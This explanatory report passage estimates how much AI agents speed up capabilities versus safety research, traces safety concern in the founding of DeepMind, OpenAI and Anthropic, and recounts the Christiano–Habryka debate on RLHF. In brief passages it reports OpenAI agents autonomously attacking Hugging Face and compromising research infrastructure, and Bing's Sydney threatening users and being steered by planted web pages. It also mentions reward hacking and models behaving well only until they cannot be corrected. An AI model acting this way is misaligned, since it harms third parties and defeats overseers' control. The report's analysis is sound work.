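Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out the speed-up from the amount of code. Kwa (2026), whose conclusions some colleagues at METR dispute, starts from a standard economic formula in which research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

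The formula assumes that code can replace other work to a particular extent, but Kwa found that changing this assumption hardly affects the estimated overall gain. If code is a poor substitute, researchers must have moved their time to other tasks, and merging eight times as much code means that AI made coding about 23 times as fast. If code is a very good substitute, they must have spent nearly all their time on it, and coding became only about four times as fast. The overall gain is between 2.7 and 3.1 in both cases.

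Code quality matters more. In METR's early trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is moderately padded, and AI speeds up routine code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. People also use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Allowing for all this, Kwa's final estimate of the gain from coding agents alone is about 2.5.

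That is the gain per researcher, but a company's progress also depends on computing power (compute), and more productive staff do not make its chips run faster. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would then make the company's research only about 1.8 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's statement in April that the effect of AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace. Under the same formula, the staff's fourfold estimate would imply a pace 2.1 times as fast. So if Anthropic was right about its overall pace, either the staff estimated too high or labour counts for less than the formula assumes.

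METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable concern for a safety-minded company, though the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the findings.

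Tadepalli (2026) reports in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR attributed 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half. Part of the disagreement is about how to classify the acceleration from extra chips, since on Tadepalli's account AI makes those chips worth buying by making researchers more productive. The classification makes little difference to the pace of capabilities progress, but it matters for policy, because limits on research compute would slow a company more if Tadepalli is right.

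### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts as slow as they were. Anthropic has already run into this: once engineers were merging much more code, human code review became a bottleneck. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. Suppose that AI can do a share p of the work s times as fast, and that the rest takes as long as before. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so

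speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

The law shows how the same AI could help capabilities research more than safety research. Suppose that AI makes 80 per cent of capabilities work and 50 per cent of safety work ten times as fast. These shares are illustrative, as nobody has measured the real ones. Capabilities research speeds up by 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6 times, and safety research by 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times. The relative speed-up of safety research is therefore about one half. In the running example, safety researchers would do about 255 units of work before AI reached a dangerous level, instead of 500.

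A stronger model that does the same tasks faster makes this worse. If AI did its share of both kinds of work instantly, the speed-ups would be 5 and 2, and the safety total would fall to 200 units.

Safety researchers would therefore gain more from widening the range of tasks AI can do than from speeding up the tasks it already does. With the capabilities speed-up held at 3.6, the total would rise from 255 units to 277 if AI did its half of safety work 100 times as fast instead of 10 times. The total would rise to 304 if AI instead did 60 per cent of safety work at the original tenfold speed. This supports the effort to automate conceptual research, or at least to turn more of it into experiments, even though agents are already far better at experiments.

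Amdahl's law is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. If they did, engineers who spend half their time on code could at most double their code output, however fast AI became, because the other half of their work would take as long as before. Kwa points out that an eightfold rise in code output exceeds this limit. Anthropic's engineers must have changed how they work, for instance by running experiments to answer questions they would once have thought through.

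Safety researchers can also try many options instead of reasoning out the best one, but only when an experiment can show which is best. A researcher can test twenty ways to speed up a training run and keep the fastest, but would still have to decide which of twenty definitions of honesty is right. So Amdahl's law may describe conceptual safety research better than it describes engineering.

### How the companies divide labour and compute

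A company can also make up for a low relative speed-up by giving safety researchers more of the AI labour. OpenAI has not reported how many of the 3.1 agent-workdays go to safety. It sorts its agents' output by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, so an agent that writes a test for deception and one that writes faster training code both count as building. Anthropic's June figures do not separate safety staff from other staff either.

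One of the few safety-specific figures comes from the poll of Anthropic's alignment managers, whose willingness to give up staff for AI tools implied a speed-up of 1.1 to 1.3 times. The gap between this figure and the fourfold estimate is weak evidence that safety gains far less, because the managers answered in late 2025, before Mythos Preview, and were asked about giving up colleagues rather than how much more they produced.

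Anthropic's September disclosure includes how the company split its compute between AI development and safety research during one week in July, as IT之家 notes. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute is not the same as its share of the company's effort. This makes it hard to judge Anthropic's commitment to safety from the split. OpenAI's September disclosure doesn't include a similar breakdown.

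If safety research needs less compute, it may also gain more from extra labour. If AI quadrupled the labour in both fields while compute stayed fixed, capabilities research would speed up 2.1 times under Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55. An illustrative exponent of 0.8 for safety research would give a speed-up of 3.0 times, making the relative speed-up 1.4 instead of one half. Even the direction of the effect is therefore uncertain, and depends on whether scarce chips hold back capabilities research more than hard judgements hold back safety research.

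In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that every company log the purpose of each computing job and publish the share that goes to capabilities. They concede that companies under pressure could game the basic version, but think that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. Someone would still have to decide how to classify work that serves both capabilities and safety, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably.

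### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August 2026

Two sets of restrictions at OpenAI show what happens to compute when a company limits some of its research for safety reasons. The first came after the company's AI autonomously launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Fortune (2026).

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down its training container service, which provides isolated environments where models can run code as they learn. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Other research continued. Some of the affected work resumed under stronger controls, while the rest stayed on hold.

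The compute going into reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the restrictions. Most of the compute OpenAI still used for experiments with Astra, its new class of model, went to testing the safety and security improvements. So for about two weeks, the restrictions slowed capabilities research and moved compute toward safety.

The second set mainly shifted computing power from Astra-class models to other models. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, and required researchers to run Astra only in more secure environments. Over the following week, in the workloads OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting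 about 85 per cent of the fall.

The 17.2 per cent rise for other models offset most of Astra's much larger percentage fall because those models had far more compute to begin with. OpenAI's percentages imply that Astra had about a quarter of the total. For every 100 processors in use before the restriction, the number used for Astra fell from about 25 to 10, and the number used for other models rose from about 75 to 87. The total fell by about 2 per cent.

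OpenAI's explanation is that compute stays valuable and flexible when a company restricts one use of it. Researchers who could no longer run an experiment on Astra had other experiments waiting, and the company had no reason to leave expensive chips idle. The data cover only one week and one type of training, but staff at OpenAI described the same thing.

How much the August restriction slowed capabilities depends on the purpose of the other experiments. If they tested training methods that OpenAI could later apply to Astra, the restriction delayed little. If they only improved smaller models, it may have slowed frontier development without reducing the company's total research activity. OpenAI has not said which was the case, or whether any of the freed compute went to safety research. It argues that discussions about the pace of AI should cover where restricted compute goes next. The July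 restrictions affected a service that many kinds of training shared, so researchers had fewer places to move their work. When a rule covers only the most capable model, they can still use the rest of the company's chips.

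## Safety concern in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Concern about safety may already have advanced AI capabilities by leading people to start some of the companies that build AI. People who worried about AI risk helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and critics say that they started the race they were afraid of.

The accusation combines three claims: that concern about AI risk motivated the founders, that it brought them money or staff, and that AI would have advanced more slowly without that concern. Interviews, court evidence and grant records provide a good deal of evidence about the first two. The third is a counterfactual, so judging it means relying on what rivals were doing at the time and who else was willing to pay.

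### DeepMind, 2010

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do practically any cognitive task a person can. According to TIME, Legg was a software engineer when a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil prompted him to forecast a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028. He took the forecast seriously enough to start a doctorate in AI in 2003.

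Legg also had contact with the people who worried most about such systems. The biographical page *Shane Legg* records that his doctorate won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called MIRI, which the self-taught AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded. But Yudkowsky's warnings probably did not give Legg the idea of building AGI, since Legg returned to university because of Kurzweil's forecast.

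The concern was nonetheless real. Legg went on to lead DeepMind's AGI safety team, and raised the risks with job applicants to see how they reacted. But safety was one motive among several. *Book review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, describes Hassabis as a self-identified pure scientist who wants to understand reality better than Newton and Einstein did.

There is better evidence that the safety community brought DeepMind money. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money* that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm put in £1.4 million and became DeepMind's first major backer. According to LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, Hassabis and Thiel met at an annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel funded. But Thiel does not seem to have invested out of concern about safety. In Mallaby's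 account, Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet, and he had stopped investing by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream.

Two other early investors were worried about AI risk. Elon Musk invested after Hassabis remarked that a colony on Mars would be no refuge if superintelligent machines followed people there. Jaan Tallinn, who had made a fortune from Skype, also invested and joined the board. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* reports that Tallinn was sceptical of AI risk until a four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in 2009.

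### OpenAI, 2015

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, after Musk had tried and failed to buy it. At Musk's birthday party in July 2015, Google's Larry Page described a future in which many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. In April 2026, Musk testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the company exists because of that insult (Fortune, 2026).

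Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its charitable mission and so had an interest in presenting its origins as pure, which makes evidence from 2015 more useful. In an email that May, which the lawsuit later made public, Sam Altman told Musk that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Other evidence submitted before the trial shows that the two agreed to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

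These documents show that Altman and Musk discussed the danger before they had a company to defend. They don't show how much it motivated either of them. Musk was rich and feared AI, so Altman's emails to him were also a sales pitch. Musk had other motives too. Metz and colleagues mention his anger at losing DeepMind, and report that in late 2017 he tried to take control of OpenAI and turn it into a commercial operation allied with Tesla.

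The jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the trial did not settle what the founders owed to their original mission. A trial lawyer quoted in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) said the finding left open how freely nonprofits can restructure after making commitments to donors and the public.

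Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years. He also testified that he recruited Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, after which Page never spoke to Musk again, according to Emirates 24|7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Safety concern therefore helped supply both money and staff at the start. The money that made OpenAI large came from Microsoft, which invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, more than 300 times what Musk gave. Musk's lawyer cited the $13 billion figure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

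### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

In March 2017, the foundation Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. The foundation's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with another board member, oversaw its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says that OpenAI first asked about funding for safety research, and that the foundation proposed this grant in response. The money was not restricted to safety, and most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art.

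Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not the money. It wanted to be closely involved with one of the few organisations trying to build transformative AI, and thought that only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It reasoned that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy did not mention in its published reasons that the money might speed up AI, but it said it could not communicate its full thinking.

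The foundation disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It relied largely on its technical advisers' views when it chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates. The foundation therefore had close ties to one of the labs it was judging, but this does not prove that the choice was wrong, and most experts would have named the same two labs.

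Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI needed the money from the $30 million grant less than the endorsement, which gave it the standing of a safety organisation. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined, but it was a nominal sum for OpenAI. This argument underrates the money. OpenAI's founders had announced up to $1 billion in pledges, but Musk actually contributed $38 million, so the grant was a substantial addition.

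Whether the grant sped up AI depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. Defenders of the grant say that OpenAI was already running and would have turned to investors sooner or asked its original backers for more. One suggests that the grant may even have slowed AI by delaying the for-profit company. Critics reply that machine learning research is uncertain, so extra money lets a lab make more attempts before it has to impress a large investor. Microsoft didn't invest its $1 billion until 2019, so a shortage of money in 2018 could have mattered. But a well-connected lab with famous staff could probably have replaced $10 million a year, so the grant is weak evidence that safety funding changed the pace of AI.

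### Anthropic, 2021

Amodei led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020. Metz and colleagues report that Amodei thought the Microsoft deal was making OpenAI too commercial and, with other researchers, asked the board to remove Altman. They left when this failed, and in 2021 a group of about 15 founded Anthropic. Semafor's sources also say they left partly because they thought OpenAI wasn't focused enough on safety. Both accounts use anonymous sources, and a dispute over safety is hard to separate from one over leadership. But their willingness to leave the lab that had just built GPT-3 suggests that their concern about safety was sincere.

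The link between safety concern and money is clearest in Anthropic's early funding. Tallinn led the first round, of $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook cofounder whose fortune funded Open Philanthropy, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second round, of $580 million, and bought about $500 million in non-voting shares. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried were all prominent funders of work on AI risk.

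Tallinn had doubts from the beginning. Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that a safety-focused company was welcome, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed up development. Tallinn defended the investment as part of a strategy to "displace money that doesn't care", but by then thought the strategy had failed. Anthropic and the other labs had declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and Tallinn said that even conscientious companies could no longer keep AI under control.

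### How more companies could mean a faster race

Critics can accept that all of these founders were sincere. Hassabis had hoped to bring the best AI developers together in one project, similar to the Manhattan Project. In an April 2026 interview with the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu, Tallinn described the plan as building a comfortable lead, then stopping and using the lead to work on safety. A company two years ahead of everyone else can pause for most of that time and stay in front, but if four companies are within months of each other, one that pauses falls behind.

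On this view, OpenAI's founding did the most damage because it created the second company. Mallaby reports that Musk and Reid Hoffman, both of whom backed OpenAI, attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board in August 2015 and heard the company's plans. OpenAI launched a few months later, and Hassabis felt that the two men had double-crossed DeepMind.

A cautious company can add to competitive pressure without meaning to, as Anthropic may have done in 2022 just by having a chatbot it could release. According to Mallaby, OpenAI launched ChatGPT hastily late that year because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic was in fact holding Claude back, and Tallinn told Semafor that the company could have released it much earlier but waited to deal with safety concerns. After ChatGPT's success, Google rushed out its own chatbot. The rumour probably brought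 ChatGPT's launch forward by months at most, since OpenAI already had the technology.

Safety concern may also help capabilities research by attracting staff, even when it brings in no money. Tallinn suggested to Hsu that leaders who acknowledge the danger have more legitimacy with talented researchers, who understand that AI could get out of control. He added that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had to spend billions on recruiting, perhaps partly because he dismisses the risk.

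### Whether others would have built the same systems

The usual defence, that the founders and funders were replaceable, is least convincing for DeepMind in 2010. Few people were interested in AI then, and Thiel was attracted to it partly because it was unfashionable. Without Yudkowsky's introduction, DeepMind might have started later or not at all.

But the field did not depend on DeepMind for long. In autumn 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto published a neural network that recognised objects in pictures with surprising accuracy, then auctioned their services. Google won with a bid of $44 million, against Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu. DeepMind had also made an offer but soon withdrew. So within about two years of DeepMind's founding, much richer companies were competing for AI researchers because of a result DeepMind had not produced. DeepMind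 did reach some milestones early. For example, its program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, about ten years earlier than most researchers had expected. But by then DeepMind had Google's money and computers, so the result can't be attributed entirely to Thiel's £1.4 million.

Replaceability is hardest to judge for OpenAI. Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI. This suggests that powerful AI was coming anyway, but also that nobody else was about to build a serious rival to Google. As late as 2017, Open Philanthropy could name only one other company, Vicarious, that might belong in the same group as OpenAI and DeepMind.

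Google also had the means to develop large language models first, and its researchers invented the transformer, the design on which GPT models are built. Yet around 2019 DeepMind underestimated the gains from making models bigger, and it fell behind for a while. Bill Gates still doubted in early 2022 that large language models could work. Someone would probably have bet on large language models as OpenAI did eventually, but companies that could easily have afforded to were in no hurry. OpenAI's founding is therefore the one most likely to have sped up AI substantially, perhaps by a year or more. How much of that speedup was due to safety concern depends on whether Musk would have started a rival lab out of resentment alone.

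By 2021, the case that investors were replaceable was much stronger. GPT-3 had shown what language models could do, and Amodei's team had built it. Tallinn argues that founders like these have no trouble raising money, and that venture capitalists would otherwise have funded Anthropic from the start, as they did other companies formed by former OpenAI staff. Tallinn has a stake in this conclusion, but it is supported by the investments Anthropic had accepted by late 2023, $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google. If finding other investors had delayed Anthropic by six months, the frontier would have been delayed by less, because OpenAI and Google were also advancing it.

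This defence raises a problem for Tallinn's strategy. An investor who takes a careless investor's place in Anthropic's funding round leaves that investor free to put the money into a different AI company.

Anthropic's founders were harder to replace than their investors. Had they stayed at OpenAI, they would presumably have kept building larger models, perhaps faster, because one lab would have had both their skills and all of OpenAI's computing power. Competition from Anthropic may have sped up AI progress more than their departure slowed OpenAI, but nobody has shown that it did.

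### Influence at the frontier

Even if another company would have taken its place, an AI company can still do good if it behaves better than that company would have. In 2017, Open Philanthropy expected leading AI companies to be essential to creating good conditions for safety research, to making the subject respectable and to shaping policy. Others add that if everyone who worried about AI refused to build it, only people who cared less would be left to do so. Like Anthropic's bet, this defence depends on the company doing little to speed up the arrival of powerful AI.

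Attempts to secure that influence through boards have a poor record. DeepMind's founders turned down a more generous offer from Facebook because Facebook would not accept their conditions, a ban on military uses and an independent board to oversee AGI. Google accepted them, but Musk and Hoffman went on to back a rival after attending the resulting ethics board's first meeting. At OpenAI, the researchers who wanted Altman removed failed to persuade the board. A later board dismissed him in November 2023, but investors and staff forced it to reinstate him within five days.

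Tallinn declined a seat on Anthropic's board because he saw a conflict of interest with campaigning for AI safety. He told Hsu that each stakeholder had less say as the company grew. He was not directly involved in Anthropic's 2026 decision to delay releasing its model Mythos, but he called the delay the first serious counterexample to the view that AI companies will not restrain themselves, and hoped it would relieve the pressure on others. Only a company at the frontier could have delayed such a model, because nobody else had one.

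That is evidence for the defence, though it covers only one decision. It also has to be weighed against the downside of having rivals watch the company. If OpenAI and Google take notice when Anthropic delays a model, they will also take notice when it releases one or is rumoured to be about to.

### Paying for safety with the returns

Tallinn's remaining defence of investing in AI is that it pays for safety work. His donations rise with the value of his investments, and the money is most needed if AI advances quickly, which is when shares in AI companies should be worth most. Safety research is a small enough field for a few rich donors to matter. Tallinn told Hsu that the world spends about $1 trillion a year on building AI and less than $1 billion on making it safe.

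Shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly, and Tallinn concedes that the policy works less well if powerful AI arrives very soon. Suppose the field that does 100 units of safety research a year has five years left, and an investor can sell only after four. If the proceeds then double the field's output, the total rises from 500 units to 600. But if the investment also brought powerful AI forward by six months, the field would lose six months of research at the doubled rate, or 100 units, which would cancel the whole gain.

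That is a reasonable gamble for someone who bought Anthropic shares in 2021 if other investors were waiting to buy them, because the purchase would have changed the date very little. It would have been a much worse gamble for an investor whose money decided whether a company existed.

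## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and ChatGPT

People worried about AI have founded companies and also developed techniques that the industry uses. The most disputed of these techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Alignment researchers began developing it in 2017 for their own work, and OpenAI used it five years later to train ChatGPT. In early 2023, Paul Christiano, who had led much of the research, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, debated on the forum how much RLHF had sped up AI. Their exchange is one of the few attempts to quantify a spillover from safety research.

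### Learning from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, someone has to define the reward. This is easy for a computer game that keeps score, but hard for a task like scrambling an egg. A rough measure of success can lead to reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) linked this problem to the worry that AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with human values, and proposed learning the reward from people's judgements. The coauthors included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic.

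People can't judge everything a system does while it practises for thousands of hours. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the reward model, to predict people's judgements. Three processes run side by side:

1. The system practises the task and changes its behaviour to get higher scores from the reward model.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
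3. The reward model adjusts its scores to fit the person's choices.

If the reward model gives two clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win. The researchers used about an hour of human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand.

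Christiano explained the purpose of this work in a January 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people to judge a model's actions, perhaps with AI help, and train it to act in ways they rate highly. He expected simple versions of this method to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well only until people could no longer correct it. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive to train on, so they took little interest in the deeper problems. He wanted to show that the basic method worked so that research on those problems could begin.

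### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

Christiano hoped to have RLHF working on language models by mid-2018. OpenAI finished its first such project in 2019, under Geoffrey Irving, who later left for DeepMind. Christiano took over the team and left in early 2021, when Jan Leike succeeded him.

The team's best-known result was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, which is often not what a user wants. Given a request in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more requests for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write good responses and trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained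 a reward model on the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to raise the scores the reward model gave to the model's responses. They added a penalty for moving too far from the imitation-trained version, because a model that moves too far can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3's prompt included examples of what to do. Other contractors, who had supplied none of the training data, had similar preferences.

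This training used less than 2 per cent as much computing power as GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted, spending money on aligning existing models was more effective than spending it on training larger ones. This gave companies a commercial reason to work on alignment. InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 when it was supposed to stick to a given text. But it usually followed harmful instructions, and when asked to be toxic it was more toxic than GPT-3.

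In early 2022, OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for developers using its systems, after more than a year of testing with customers, according to its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. ChatGPT followed in November. OpenAI trained it with the same methods, but trainers also wrote example conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant (OpenAI, 2022). The underlying model came from the newer GPT-3.5 series and had finished training early that year. Anyone could use ChatGPT for free.

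### Christiano's defence

Two months after ChatGPT's launch, Christiano argued that RLHF was still not very important to companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought this would also make it more certain that someone would develop it. He also expected safety research to account for only a small part of progress in capabilities, because few people do it and they are not trying to speed AI up.

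In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is just over four days.

He also doubts that keeping AI less useful would gain much time, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest faster once they realised their mistake. He compares this strategy to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones.

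As a benefit of RLHF, Christiano points out that later alignment proposals, such as debate, use the same ingredients, especially a reward learned from expensive human judgements. He says OpenAI's researchers developed RLHF before it mattered commercially, and that other developers would have done so once it did. If he is right, the early work gave alignment researchers a head start without giving companies the technique much sooner than they would otherwise have had it.

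However, the head start was less valuable than Christiano had hoped. He expected debate and similar methods to start working on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but was wrong by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up research did not work well on GPT-3 either. He considers this the strongest argument against the value of his work, because researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and studied other approaches in the meantime.

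### Habryka's reply and the Bing chatbot

Habryka was baffled that anyone could call RLHF commercially unimportant just after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He said that no other capabilities-focused lab had set up RLHF between the two releases except Anthropic, which shared many of the same people. He also recalled that researchers who worked on RLHF used to tell him that nobody else was likely to do it. He argued that they could hardly take credit for its benefits on those grounds and then deny responsibility for its harms by saying somebody else would have done it. Christiano replied that he had always expected RLHF to happen sooner or later.

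Habryka's claim that RLHF was the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT is too strong, because ChatGPT also had a better underlying model. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its conversational format, easy access and the public's failure to notice how far language models had come. The history supports him, since developers had already been able to use OpenAI's instruction-following models for well over a year, and those models had caused far less excitement.

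It is harder to judge how much RLHF improved the model itself. Christiano thought OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was only modestly better than text-davinci-002. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning with a reward model, and text-davinci-002 to imitate responses that reviewers rated highly. But both methods depend on human ratings, so the comparison is weak evidence of how companies would have managed without such ratings. The models may also have differed in other ways. Ouyang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison and found a substantial but not overwhelming advantage, with contractors preferring InstructGPT about 73 per cent of the time to a model that had only learned to imitate human-written responses.

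Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing, codenamed Sydney, that sometimes insulted and threatened users. In February 2023, Habryka described it as an apparent natural experiment in training a chatbot without RLHF. Based on outside guesses about its training, he believed that Microsoft had instead used ordinary supervised training on chat transcripts. If so, the next best technique had produced something he considered "economically unviable".

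One reply was that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, both trained without reinforcement learning, did not. Sydney could also search the web, which let users plant pages to manipulate it. Habryka accepted that poor data might be the cause, but offered to bet that Sydney would keep failing much worse than ChatGPT if Microsoft relied only on further supervised training.

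Another commenter guessed that RLHF mainly prevents terrible answers rather than improving good ones. This would support Habryka's argument, because a large company may decide whether to release a chatbot based on its worst answers. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI put a great deal of effort into making a chatbot that journalists couldn't trick into making racist statements, and users still found ways around the training. RLHF therefore seems to have reduced a real commercial obstacle without removing it. But Sydney is weak evidence that only RLHF could have done this, since it was a single product and outsiders had to guess how Microsoft had trained it.

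### From $10 billion to weeks

Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano called this totally unreasonable, but much of the disagreement turned out to be about what counted as AI investment.

Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that the total could vary by about 50 per cent from year to year, and that half of this variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on which products succeeded. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20 per cent of that half, which he thought was about right for the most successful AI product in years.

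Ten billion dollars is 2 per cent of $500 billion and 5 per cent of $200 billion. Christiano was happy to accept an increase of this size. He guessed that it could bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He did not show a calculation, but if progress were proportional to investment, a year with 2 to 5 per cent more money would contain an extra 1.0 to 2.6 weeks of progress. Extra money usually buys less than proportional progress, partly because skilled researchers are scarce, so less than a week is plausible. Christiano estimated one to four weeks for the ChatGPT release as a whole, which he thought had also sped up AI in other ways.

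Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought much of the new money would be aimed directly at AGI, and would therefore bring it closer by three to five times as much per dollar as other AI spending. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far more intense, which raises the average.

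| Assumption | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | About 2–5% of the total, on Habryka's broad definition | $10 billion, or 2–5% of the total |
| Effect of this money on AGI's arrival | Like other AI investment | 3–5 times as much per dollar |
| Small chance of a huge effect on the race | Not counted separately | Raises the estimate |
| ChatGPT brought AGI forward by | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
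| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | Small, because supervised training would have done almost as well | At least half |

The last row matters most for judging safety research. If RLHF caused at least half of ChatGPT's effect, Habryka's figures imply that RLHF brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thinks most of the one-to-four-week acceleration he estimates would have happened without RLHF. The two therefore disagree more about the effect of RLHF than about the effect of ChatGPT.

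The multiplier of three to five is the weakest part of Habryka's estimate. He derived it from an earlier guess, which he described as random, that spending on AI applications speeds up AGI a tenth as much as spending on direct research. A popular chatbot could easily have drawn much of the new money into applications.

The estimate also depends on how soon something else would have attracted investors' attention. Christiano thought GPT-4 probably would have done so. OpenAI released it in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same boom, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by about 15 weeks and AGI by less, because AI was already advancing before the boom. Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks would then be too high. The upper limit would be higher if GPT-4 had also gone largely unnoticed without a popular chatbot.

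Christiano suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. If a boom adds $100 billion a year to AI investment and ChatGPT started it 15 weeks early, the extra spending comes to about $29 billion, nearly three times Habryka's figure, even though the boom arrives only 15 weeks sooner.

### Investment and imitators after ChatGPT

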